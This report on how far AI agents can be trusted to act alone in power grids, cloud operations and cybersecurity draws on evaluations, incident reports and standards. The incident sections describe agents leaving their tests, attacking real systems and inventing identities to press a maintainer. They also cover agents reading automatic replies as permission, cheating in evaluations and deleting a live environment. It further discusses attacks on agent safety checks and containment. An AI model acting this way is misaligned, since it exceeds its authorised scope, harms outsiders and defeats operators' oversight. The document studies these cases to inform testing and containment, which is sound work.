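Grid-Agent, an experimental system, tries to fix overloads and voltage problems. A second agent tests each proposed fix in an isolated simulation, and the system can roll back changes before it accepts them. Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that this kind of evidence shows grid agents are feasible but not that they are robust enough to deploy. Most evaluations use benchmark grids, curated simulations or past records, which don't fully represent cascading failures, corrupted measurements, outdated network maps or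 failed tools. Al-Refai and colleagues want researchers to report how often agents take unsafe actions and how serious those actions are, along with the share of tasks completed.

A separate check on an agent's actions may not be independent if both use the same data. Suppose a line that can carry 130 megawatts is carrying 125, but a tampered meter reports 80. The agent proposes adding 20. A simulator using the same reading calculates a load of 100, so the check passes and the real load rises to 145. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviews several grid agents and safety checks and finds that none of the earlier studies tested them by corrupting the evidence that both the agent and its check relied on. Operators could run this test in a simulator at little cost.

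The same review describes NRT-Bench, in which attackers conversed with teams of language models running a simulated nuclear control room. Over several turns, the attackers could cause the teams to lose critical safety functions. This suggests that several agents checking one another are a poor substitute for physical protection. It doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a real plant, which would also have that protection.

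*A-CPES* would keep agents out of the fastest control loops. Protection equipment acts within milliseconds or seconds and has to behave predictably, whereas agents are most useful for decisions that take minutes to days and that people already make from many kinds of information. *A-CPES* chooses an agent's position by how much of that information the decision needs, how physically irreversible a mistake would be, and how much time a person has to react. The last criterion helps show when an approval step is only nominal, because a person can't meaningfully approve an action that has to happen in half a second.

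Researchers have been cautious about autonomy even in buildings, where many mistakes only make people uncomfortable. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) found no study that let a language model take high-risk actions, such as starting emergency ventilation or shutting down a boiler, without human oversight. Some models did control comfort settings directly. According to the review, going further would require fixed fallback controllers and independent sensor watchdogs, which current prototypes lack.

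### What official bodies ask for as autonomy rises

Cybersecurity and security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) in December 2025. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical processes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out provisional autonomy levels in NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has levels of its own. The three compare as follows:

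| Body | How it grades autonomy | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | No levels; it separates passive systems that recommend from active ones that influence control | Staged tests, monitoring, human intervention points, and thresholds for returning to systems without AI |
| NRC | From 0 (no AI) through insight, collaboration and supervised operation to 4 (fully autonomous) | Possibly more regulatory scrutiny at higher levels; no list of tests for each |
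| EASA | Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them as a team, Level 3 is advanced automation | Evidence on training data, operating conditions, explanations and human factors, according to the level and the safety risk |

CISA and its partners are the most direct about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems that include real hardware but aren't in service, and continuing in production only after enough of this testing. The guidance is voluntary and gives no failure rates or numbers of trials, so each operator has to decide how much testing is enough.

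CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. But they warn that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. Human intervention is therefore a reasonable safeguard for slow decisions, but fast faults need automatic protection. The guidance suggests safety thresholds and alternative sensors, which are closer to traditional engineering.

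The NRC's scale combines autonomy with consequences. Level 1 covers AI that can't affect plant safety, security or control, including the automation of business processes. An agent that paid a nuclear plant's stationery bills without supervision would apparently be at Level 1, while one that only recommended a change to the reactor would be at Level 2. Combining the two is sensible for deciding where to direct scrutiny, but an agent's level doesn't show how much it does alone.

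The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation. Nuclear engineers already trust reactor protection systems, which have a critical role, to act without approval when measurements cross limits that people set in advance. An autonomous system, as the NRC uses the term, learns from data both what action to take and when to take it.

In October 2024 the NRC completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It describes the existing framework as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that may need clearer guidance. NRC slides list eight possible gaps, including periodic testing and monitoring, initial testing programmes that may leave out AI, and rules that assume a person will act. These gaps cover much of what an operator would need to justify autonomy. GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* reports that a joint paper by the American,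 Canadian and British nuclear regulators considers the consequences of failure and the level of autonomy, and discusses safety cases for AI.

EASA has developed the most detailed requirements for machine learning. In its guidance, it asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the training data and process suit the conditions in which the system will operate. The agency's first detailed proposal for AI rules, opened to consultation in November 2025, covers only Levels 1 and 2. It therefore includes no list of evidence for developers of Level 3 systems to produce, although those systems would depend least on people.

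### The Kiro outage

Cloud companies already let agents change live systems. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* adds that a senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

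Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports the company's view that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, but Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

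The Decoder reports that Amazon employees described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. Because these accounts conflict, the incident is poor evidence about agents in cloud operations.

Amazon is right that permissions were central. Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment with a narrower role, whatever it decided, and an engineer with Kiro's permissions could have deleted it too. But permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. If the newspaper's sources are correct, Kiro also chose badly, and outsiders can't tell whether an engineer would have done the same. Both accounts can be true, and both support restricting what an agent's credentials allow.

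Several limits might have contained the outage:

| Limit | Would it have helped? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A role that can't delete live environments | Yes, if it covered every route to deletion | Try to delete a copy using the same kind of role |
| Approval by a second person | Probably, if the request made clear that the service would go down | Mix harmful changes with real requests |
| More trials before use | Only if they included a similar problem | Run about 1,500 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing something the agent does once in 500 |
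| A rehearsed recovery | It wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but could have shortened the outage | Time a complete rebuild |

The first limit is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement or a reviewer's attention. After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with other safeguards that it doesn't describe. Peer review also protects against engineers' mistakes, but it depends on reviewers who may approve requests out of habit.

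A ban on all deletions would make the agent much less useful, since replacing broken components is routine in running a cloud service. A narrower rule would let the agent delete an environment only after its replacement was running and had passed its checks. Software can enforce this rule.

How reversible an action is also depends on how long recovery takes. A service that aims to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year, so a deletion that caused a 13-hour outage would exceed the year's allowance. The same deletion would barely matter if the team could rebuild the environment in ten minutes. An operator should therefore measure recovery time before deciding whether an agent may delete something without approval.

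Published research gives little support for broad autonomy in this area. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for network and cloud operations, examined 28 records directly. Only 13 described operational systems, and none showed broad control without human involvement. According to the survey, public benchmarks rarely include outdated documentation, failed tools or hostile input.

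Network engineers traditionally check changes before making them, for example by confirming that traffic can still reach its destination and won't loop. They can apply the same checks to changes an agent proposes. Cloud teams can also copy many of their environments, let an agent break the copies and repeat the test overnight. Grid operators can do this only in a simulator, so they must rely more on independent protection.

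## Security: cyber agents and military systems

A cloud team can let an agent break copies of its systems and repeat the test every night. Security teams want to test their agents the same way, but a security agent is skilled at breaking into systems, and in 2026 several agents reached real systems during tests.

An agent's ability to defend software is hard to separate from its ability to attack it. To repair a flaw, an agent has to understand how an attacker would use it, and it often builds a working attack to prove that the flaw is real. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The maintainers can now fix them, but a criminal could have used them to break in. Making the model worse at such work would also make it less useful for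 defence, so its owner has to control where it can act.

Adversaries also make statistical bounds less reliable, because the 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble the trials and attackers try to make sure they don't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take it over, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A company whose network had withstood 299 independent attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol could have put that model's success rate below 1%, but those attacks would have provided no evidence about the newer models.

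AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show that AI can break into any well-defended company, but it is still a good reason to treat a new attacking model as a material change, even if nothing inside the company has changed.

### Detecting, repairing and isolating

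In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a large public test of automatic software repair. Seven teams entered systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11.

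These totals combine the work of seven teams, so they overstate what any one system could do. The systems failed to repair about a fifth of the planted flaws they found, which suggests that an agent can be good enough to search for flaws alone before it is good enough to repair them alone. Repairs are also easier to judge in a competition, because the organisers know what they planted. With a real flaw, a test may confirm that the repair blocks one attack but miss another way to exploit the flaw, or a feature that the repair broke.

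In most later deployments, a person has checked repairs before they reached the live system. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. The number of accepted fixes shows that an agent is useful, but before removing the review, an organisation would also need to know how many fixes the reviewers rejected, and why.

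Security agents can have autonomy over four different actions, and an organisation should decide on each one separately:

| Action | What a mistake costs | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a flaw or an intrusion | Staff time on false alarms, or a missed attack | False alarms on ordinary days; misses in staged attacks |
| Propose a repair | A reviewer's time, or a bad repair that the reviewer accepts | The share of repairs that work and break nothing else; the reviewer's catch rate |
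| Apply a repair | A possible outage on every machine that receives it | Failures on copies and on the first few machines; time to restore the old version |
| Isolate a machine | The loss of whatever the machine was doing | Wrong isolations for each kind of machine; time to reconnect |

Applying a repair is much riskier than proposing one because the same repair often goes to many machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No AI agent was responsible, but an agent that could update every machine at once could cause the same kind of outage. A staged release limits the damage. If a company sends each repair to 100 of its 10,000 machines first, and software stops the release when those fail, a faulty repair crashes only those 100.

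Waiting for a reviewer is also risky. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An attack that takes 15 hours can start on Friday evening and finish long before anyone reads the proposed repair on Monday.

Speed matters even more for isolation, and the risk of isolating the wrong machine is fairly easy to test. Suppose an agent assesses 5,000 office laptops once each working day and wrongly isolates 0.1% of them. It would wrongly disconnect five laptops a day, or 25 a week. If there is one real intrusion a week, at least 25 of every 26 isolations would be mistakes. The company might accept this if staff can reconnect a laptop in ten minutes, since employees would lose about four hours of work a week in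 total and the agent might stop an intruder from reaching other machines. The same error rate would be intolerable for servers that run a hospital's records.

In shadow mode, the company would collect 5,000 laptop assessments in a day, more than the 2,995 without a false alarm that it needs to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It should still continue for several weeks, because one software update can make thousands of laptops look suspicious at once. Missed intrusions are much harder to measure, since real ones are rare and staged ones may not resemble the next attacker's methods. But if staff keep their existing defences, an intrusion that the agent misses leaves the company roughly where it would have been without the agent.

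An attacker who understands the agent might also trigger false alarms to make it take the company offline. A cap of 20 isolations an hour would limit this but also slow the agent's response to a real attack on hundreds of machines. The company could let the agent exceed the cap with a person's approval, provided someone is on duty at night.

### Agents that left their tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the runs within about an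 hour of discovering the activity, which had begun three days earlier.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44. The runs weren't independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Ten runs in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would take such actions again.

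It is even less suitable as a failure rate for ordinary products. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the task made it look unsolvable within the permitted scope. A company's coding assistant rarely works under such conditions. But AISI also found that some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so mistakes in the tasks don't explain every case.

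Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues simulated this kind of situation for AISI in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Other language models simulated the internet, so the agents couldn't reach real systems. Each agent faced a hard security challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

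These figures aren't failure rates for ordinary products either, because the researchers wrote scenarios that were likely to produce the behaviour and switched off Astra's cyber filters. Astra also detected some signs that it was in a simulation, which may have made it more likely to attack. But some runs reached their limit before the agent got as far as an attack, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

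Clear instructions greatly reduced out-of-scope attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. Every operator should include such a sentence because it is easy to add, but an 8% attack rate in these scenarios is far too high to rely on the sentence alone.

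Astra also asked for permission in 82% of its runs on these scenarios. Each time, the same automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking before acting makes an agent safer only if somebody answers, because the agent may take an automatic reply as approval.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models the other way round. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of 54,218 work tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. For Astra, that is about one task in 1,600. Both rankings could be right, because most work tasks give an agent little reason to leave its scope, while AISI's scenarios gave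 it a strong one. A buyer therefore can't look up how well a model keeps to its limits and has to test it on tasks like the buyer's own, including some that the agent can't complete.

Asking the agent whether an action is acceptable is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The choice of model clearly matters, but the replays started from a point where an attack was already likely.

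In other cases, models were given internet access by mistake. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment run by the testing firm Irregular had left them connected. One model recognised that its target was real and continued, another concluded that the target was simulated, and the newest model stopped.

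Three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, is less reassuring than it sounds, because the published count doesn't separate out the runs in which the model could reach outside systems. Only those runs are informative, since a model in a properly sealed environment can't reach an outsider however badly it behaves. OpenAI (2026) reports a similar accident at Irregular, where a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

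In the largest incident, also in July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR's review in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Like AISI's ten runs, those 700 weren't independent failures, because the agents were exchanging messages. A developer who tests one agent at a time can't learn how likely a thousand of them are to copy another agent's misbehavior.

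Smaller departures from the rules are common. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, by doing something out of scope or explicitly prohibited. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Parnes (2026), who works for a security vendor, counts about 30 cases disclosed by four laboratories in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* About half of those cases reached outsiders.

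### Control incidents and the October practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

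Including implicit limits matters because AISI's agents broke no written rule against contacting outsiders. But implicit limits also make the definition harder to apply, since operators may disagree about what an agent should have understood.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides instructions in a file and the agent follows them, the agencies don't treat the agent's departure from its task as the primary cause. This distinction helps investigators decide whether to look for an attacker or for a fault in the agent's behaviour, but it is less useful for deciding how much autonomy a security agent should have. Such an agent routinely reads material that attackers left behind, so an organisation that counted only control incidents could miss the agent's most likely failure, which is following an attacker's instructions.

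The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later stages. AISI's incident shows why each stage matters:

| Stage | What the practices ask for | What happened at AISI |
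|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Only the access that the task needs, a strict list of permitted connections, and a clearly stated scope | The agents had open internet access and no instruction about outsiders |
| Detect | Defined boundaries, and monitors that people have tried to defeat | General security monitoring noticed the activity after three days |
| Respond | A shutdown policy, including for failed monitors, and preserved evidence | Staff ended every run within about an hour of the discovery |
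| Recover | Checks on every layer of containment before a restart | AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most evaluations about two months later |
| Report | Notice to affected parties and government, and publication where appropriate | AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its findings |

The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Operators therefore have to show that their containment would hold against an agent that is trying to leave. After its own incident, AISI (2026) also concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during each run.

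The practices let the operator decide how many control incidents are acceptable, and they don't require a common way of counting them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short common record of each near-miss, covering the task, the boundary the agent crossed, how staff noticed and what changed before the restart. If these records also included the number of runs in which the agent could have crossed the boundary, they could be used to calculate an incident rate, which can't be done for the incidents of 2026 because that number is missing.

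### The military precedent

Armed forces have had to decide how to test autonomous systems against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use.

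Developers of an autonomous weapon have to verify and validate its hardware and software, then test it under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its task within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. After a change, testers must check that safety features still work and examine any new behaviour. In most cases, senior officials review the weapon before formal development and again before its first use in the field, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

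Defence testers have found that they can't try such a system in every situation where it might have to make a decision. If ten conditions matter, such as weather, terrain, jamming and the presence of civilians, and each has four settings, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. At ten trials a day, a team would need 287 years to try each one once, and the enemy could still introduce a condition the team hadn't included. Testers therefore have to choose a sample, use simulations for much of the rest, and limit where and when commanders may use the weapon.

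The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, including supervised ones that protect a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles. People may be too slow to approve each interception, and the targets are objects within a limited area. Isolating a laptop during a cyberattack is similar in both respects, though the stakes are much lower.

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, which is a large gap in the precedent. An agent that attacks an enemy's network doesn't need this review, even though its effects may spread beyond the target more easily than a missile's. The directive also sets no failure rate or number of trials, so senior reviewers have to judge whether the evidence is enough.

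### What a security agent could do alone

Organisations can already let agents search for flaws and intrusions without approval, if the agents can only read what they need. They can also let agents propose repairs, preferably under one known identity so that maintainers can tell which proposals come from an agent. The main limit is how many proposals people can review properly.

An agent could reasonably repair machines without human approval if staff can restore them quickly, the repair has been tested on a copy, and it is released in stages. The agent could also isolate ordinary laptops, up to a set limit. A person should approve any change to a power plant's controls, and should approve disconnecting a server that many people depend on unless that disconnection has its own tested fallback.

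An agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions or monitoring. The organisation also needs a way to stop the agent across every service it can reach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop doubted that isolating one machine would contain an agent with access to many tools and services. Revoking all the agent's credentials would be more effective, and staff should rehearse doing so.

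Agents that carry out attacks, even to test a company's defences, should run in environments with no connection to outside systems. Before relaxing this restriction, an operator would need evidence from trials in which the agent could leave its scope and had something to gain by doing so. Ruling out a departure rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials with no departures, all in a simulation realistic enough to convince the agent. GPT-6 Astra left its scope in four of 49 runs, even though researchers had told it exactly where the scope ended.

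## Who should write the standard and check compliance

An operator who wants 3,000 clean trials before relaxing a restriction has no official standard for choosing that number, and usually nobody outside the organisation checks the count. Many organisations are content with this because they think existing law, the threat of lawsuits and their own risk management are enough to govern agents, and that a fixed standard would be obsolete before anyone could use it.

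### The case for the rules that already exist

A retailer owes a customer a refund for a broken kettle whether a worker or an agent handled the claim. Consumer law and the rules on negligence and data protection apply without a clause about agents. The retailer knows more than any standards committee about its customers, the fraud it faces and how much it can afford to lose. If it has to pay for the harm its agent does, it has a reason to test the agent well, and it can use whichever tests work best at the time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority relies on existing duties like these. American regulators excluded agents from SR 26-2, which left banks to their general risk management.

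In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution and

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose extra trials would cost the retailer $40,000 in staff time, and there is a 10% chance that they would reveal a fault that would otherwise cost customers $1 million. The trials would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so skipping them would be careless. If better models cut that chance to 1%, the trials would prevent only $10,000 of expected harm, and the retailer could reasonably skip them. But a written standard that required the trials would still require them until a committee changed it.

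Committees write standards slowly. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI had slipped to late 2026 and were still unfinished in May. A vendor that updates its model every two months could release several versions while a committee discusses one draft.

Voluntary guidance can also gain force without a new law. A legal commentary on Mondaq predicts that buyers will come to expect compliance with federal guidance on agents, regulators will adopt it, and lawyers will cite it in negligence cases as evidence of reasonable care. David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, would adapt existing rules by explaining what they mean for agents, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

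### Where liability falls short

The threat of a lawsuit encourages care only to the extent that the organisation expects to pay. That amount is roughly

expected payment = d × P × min(H, A)

P is the probability of harm and H is its size. A is the most the organisation can pay, and d is the chance that a victim discovers the cause and wins compensation.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses 1% of them, each worth $30. Customers lose $3,000 a day. If one in fifty of those customers successfully pursues a refund, the retailer pays $60 a day. Going by legal costs alone, it wouldn't spend even $100 a day to prevent all the wrongful refusals. Where harm is very large, the company's legal costs are limited by what it can pay. A small company whose agent does $50 million of damage can't pay for most of it.

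Victims may not even know whom to sue. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent that, in February 2026, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. Unless someone can trace such an agent to the person who launched it, d is close to zero.

Courts also need a standard to compare an organisation's conduct with. Hand's formula requires the probability of harm, and a judge can't estimate that from a vendor's assurance that its agent is reliable. If lawyers will cite federal guidance as evidence of reasonable care, as the Mondaq commentary expects, then liability depends on someone writing a standard. Europe's Product Liability Directive raises a similar problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who notes that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. If an agent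 escaped a test, a court would have to decide whether the developer's good intentions are enough or whether to examine its precautions.

Organisations' own controls also look patchy. The Mondaq commentary cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that IT Brew cites, 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent. These figures are rough, because respondents probably differed in what they counted as full approval or an incident, but they don't suggest that most organisations have the problem under control.

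Particular tests and pass marks could become obsolete, but this is much less likely for a common form in which organisations state what an agent may do, how they tested it and what would invalidate the claim. For example, 299 trials without a failure mean the same thing whichever model produced them. Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating security products, as a precedent for keeping the structure of claims the same while the rigour of the evidence varies. A common form also helps supervisors find outliers. If nine banks cap their payment agents at $10,000 and a tenth allows $1 million, an examiner who has to read ten differently worded policies may miss the difference.

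### What present instruments establish about one agent

In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues wrote that no published standard specified how to state a deployed agent's permissions, autonomy, setting and containment in a form that others could test. The main instruments examine the organisation or the type of use:

| Instrument | What compliance shows | What it leaves unknown about one agent |
|---|---|---|
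| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | An accredited outside auditor found a well-structured system for managing AI | Whether this agent works |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The organisation has a process to govern, map, measure and manage risks | How reliable the agent is, since the framework sets no metric or threshold |
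| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | The provider has met duties on matters such as risk management, logging, accuracy, robustness and human oversight | How much the agent does alone, since the Act has no autonomy scale |

A buyer would be mistaken to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence about a particular agent, since two retailers could hold the same certificate while one lets its agent refund up to $50 and the other up to $5,000. The certificate is still useful, because an organisation with no list of its agents and nobody responsible for them is unlikely to test them well.

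### The EU AI Act and agents

The Act's duties for high-risk uses now begin in December 2027. They probably wouldn't apply to a refund agent, since the listed uses are things like hiring and credit scoring.

Gardhouse and Oueslati conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They identify five areas where it fits badly:

| Area | What the Act assumes or does | Why agents don't fit |
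|---|---|---|
| Performance | Someone can say whether an output is correct | Allocating housing aid means balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention |
| Misuse | It lists familiar attacks, such as corrupted training data | Attackers can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads |
| Privacy | Developers protect a finite set of data before release | Agents keep collecting data and move it between settings |
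| Equity | Some organisations assess effects on fundamental rights periodically | Many private employers are exempt, and an agent's decisions can change between assessments |
| Oversight | A person can understand the system and press a stop button | The agent may already have done something irreversible, and may have no safe state |

The point about oversight is the most serious for agents that move money. Whether the point about accuracy applies depends on the task. Experienced staff can usually agree whether a refund was correct, so a retailer with a narrow domain can count failures. But an agency that allocates housing may first have to define a good decision.

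Gardhouse and Oueslati would keep the EU AI Act and fill its gaps. They want the technical standards to cover agents explicitly, especially on human oversight, continuous data collection and open-ended tasks. They also want the EU's AI Office to explain what model developers must do about foreseeable uses of their models in agents, loss of control, and harm that arises only when several agents interact.

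The European Commission came closest to answering this question in September, when journalists asked about a different proposal, Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of advanced AI. Soares reports that a spokesperson said the EU already has "everything in place". The Commission also said that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. These requirements address dangerous models, but they don't settle how a hospital or employer should show that people can oversee an agent built on such a model.

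### Where NIST's work on agents stands

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched on 17 February, supports voluntary industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. By the end of October, the initiative and related NIST projects had produced principles, drafts and early research, but no standard for deciding when an agent may act alone.

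Work on standards for agent identity has advanced furthest. In January, NIST asked for comments on securing agents, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. In February, it published a concept paper on identity and authorisation that drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet every principle, and a practical guide is still to come. The principles would help the volunteer whom an agent attacked, but they would not show whether a retailer's agent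 pays the right customers.

Work on testing is at an earlier stage:

- A draft on automated benchmarks for language models was open for comment until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
- Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote in NIST's March publication on monitoring AI after release that best practices and validated methods were only beginning to emerge.
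- A programme of tests on hidden data began in July with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published on 7 August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, including of agents. Comments closed on 6 October.

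The draft framework is the most relevant to a retailer, but the retailer must choose what to measure. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed security controls for single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses.

NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows how narrow the early research has to be. It describes software that checks an agent's research report one citation at a time. Separate checks test whether the source supports the sentence, whether the agent changed "suggests" to "proves", and whether it turned a local finding into a broad claim. This works because a fixed set of documents determines what the agent may claim. A refund agent has no such set, since the customer may be lying. NIST also wants agents to use the checks to correct their reports, which would improve the reports but make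 the checks less useful as an independent test.

Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), a guide to evaluating AI, also excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, the software around the agent and test environments. It refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft on benchmarks.

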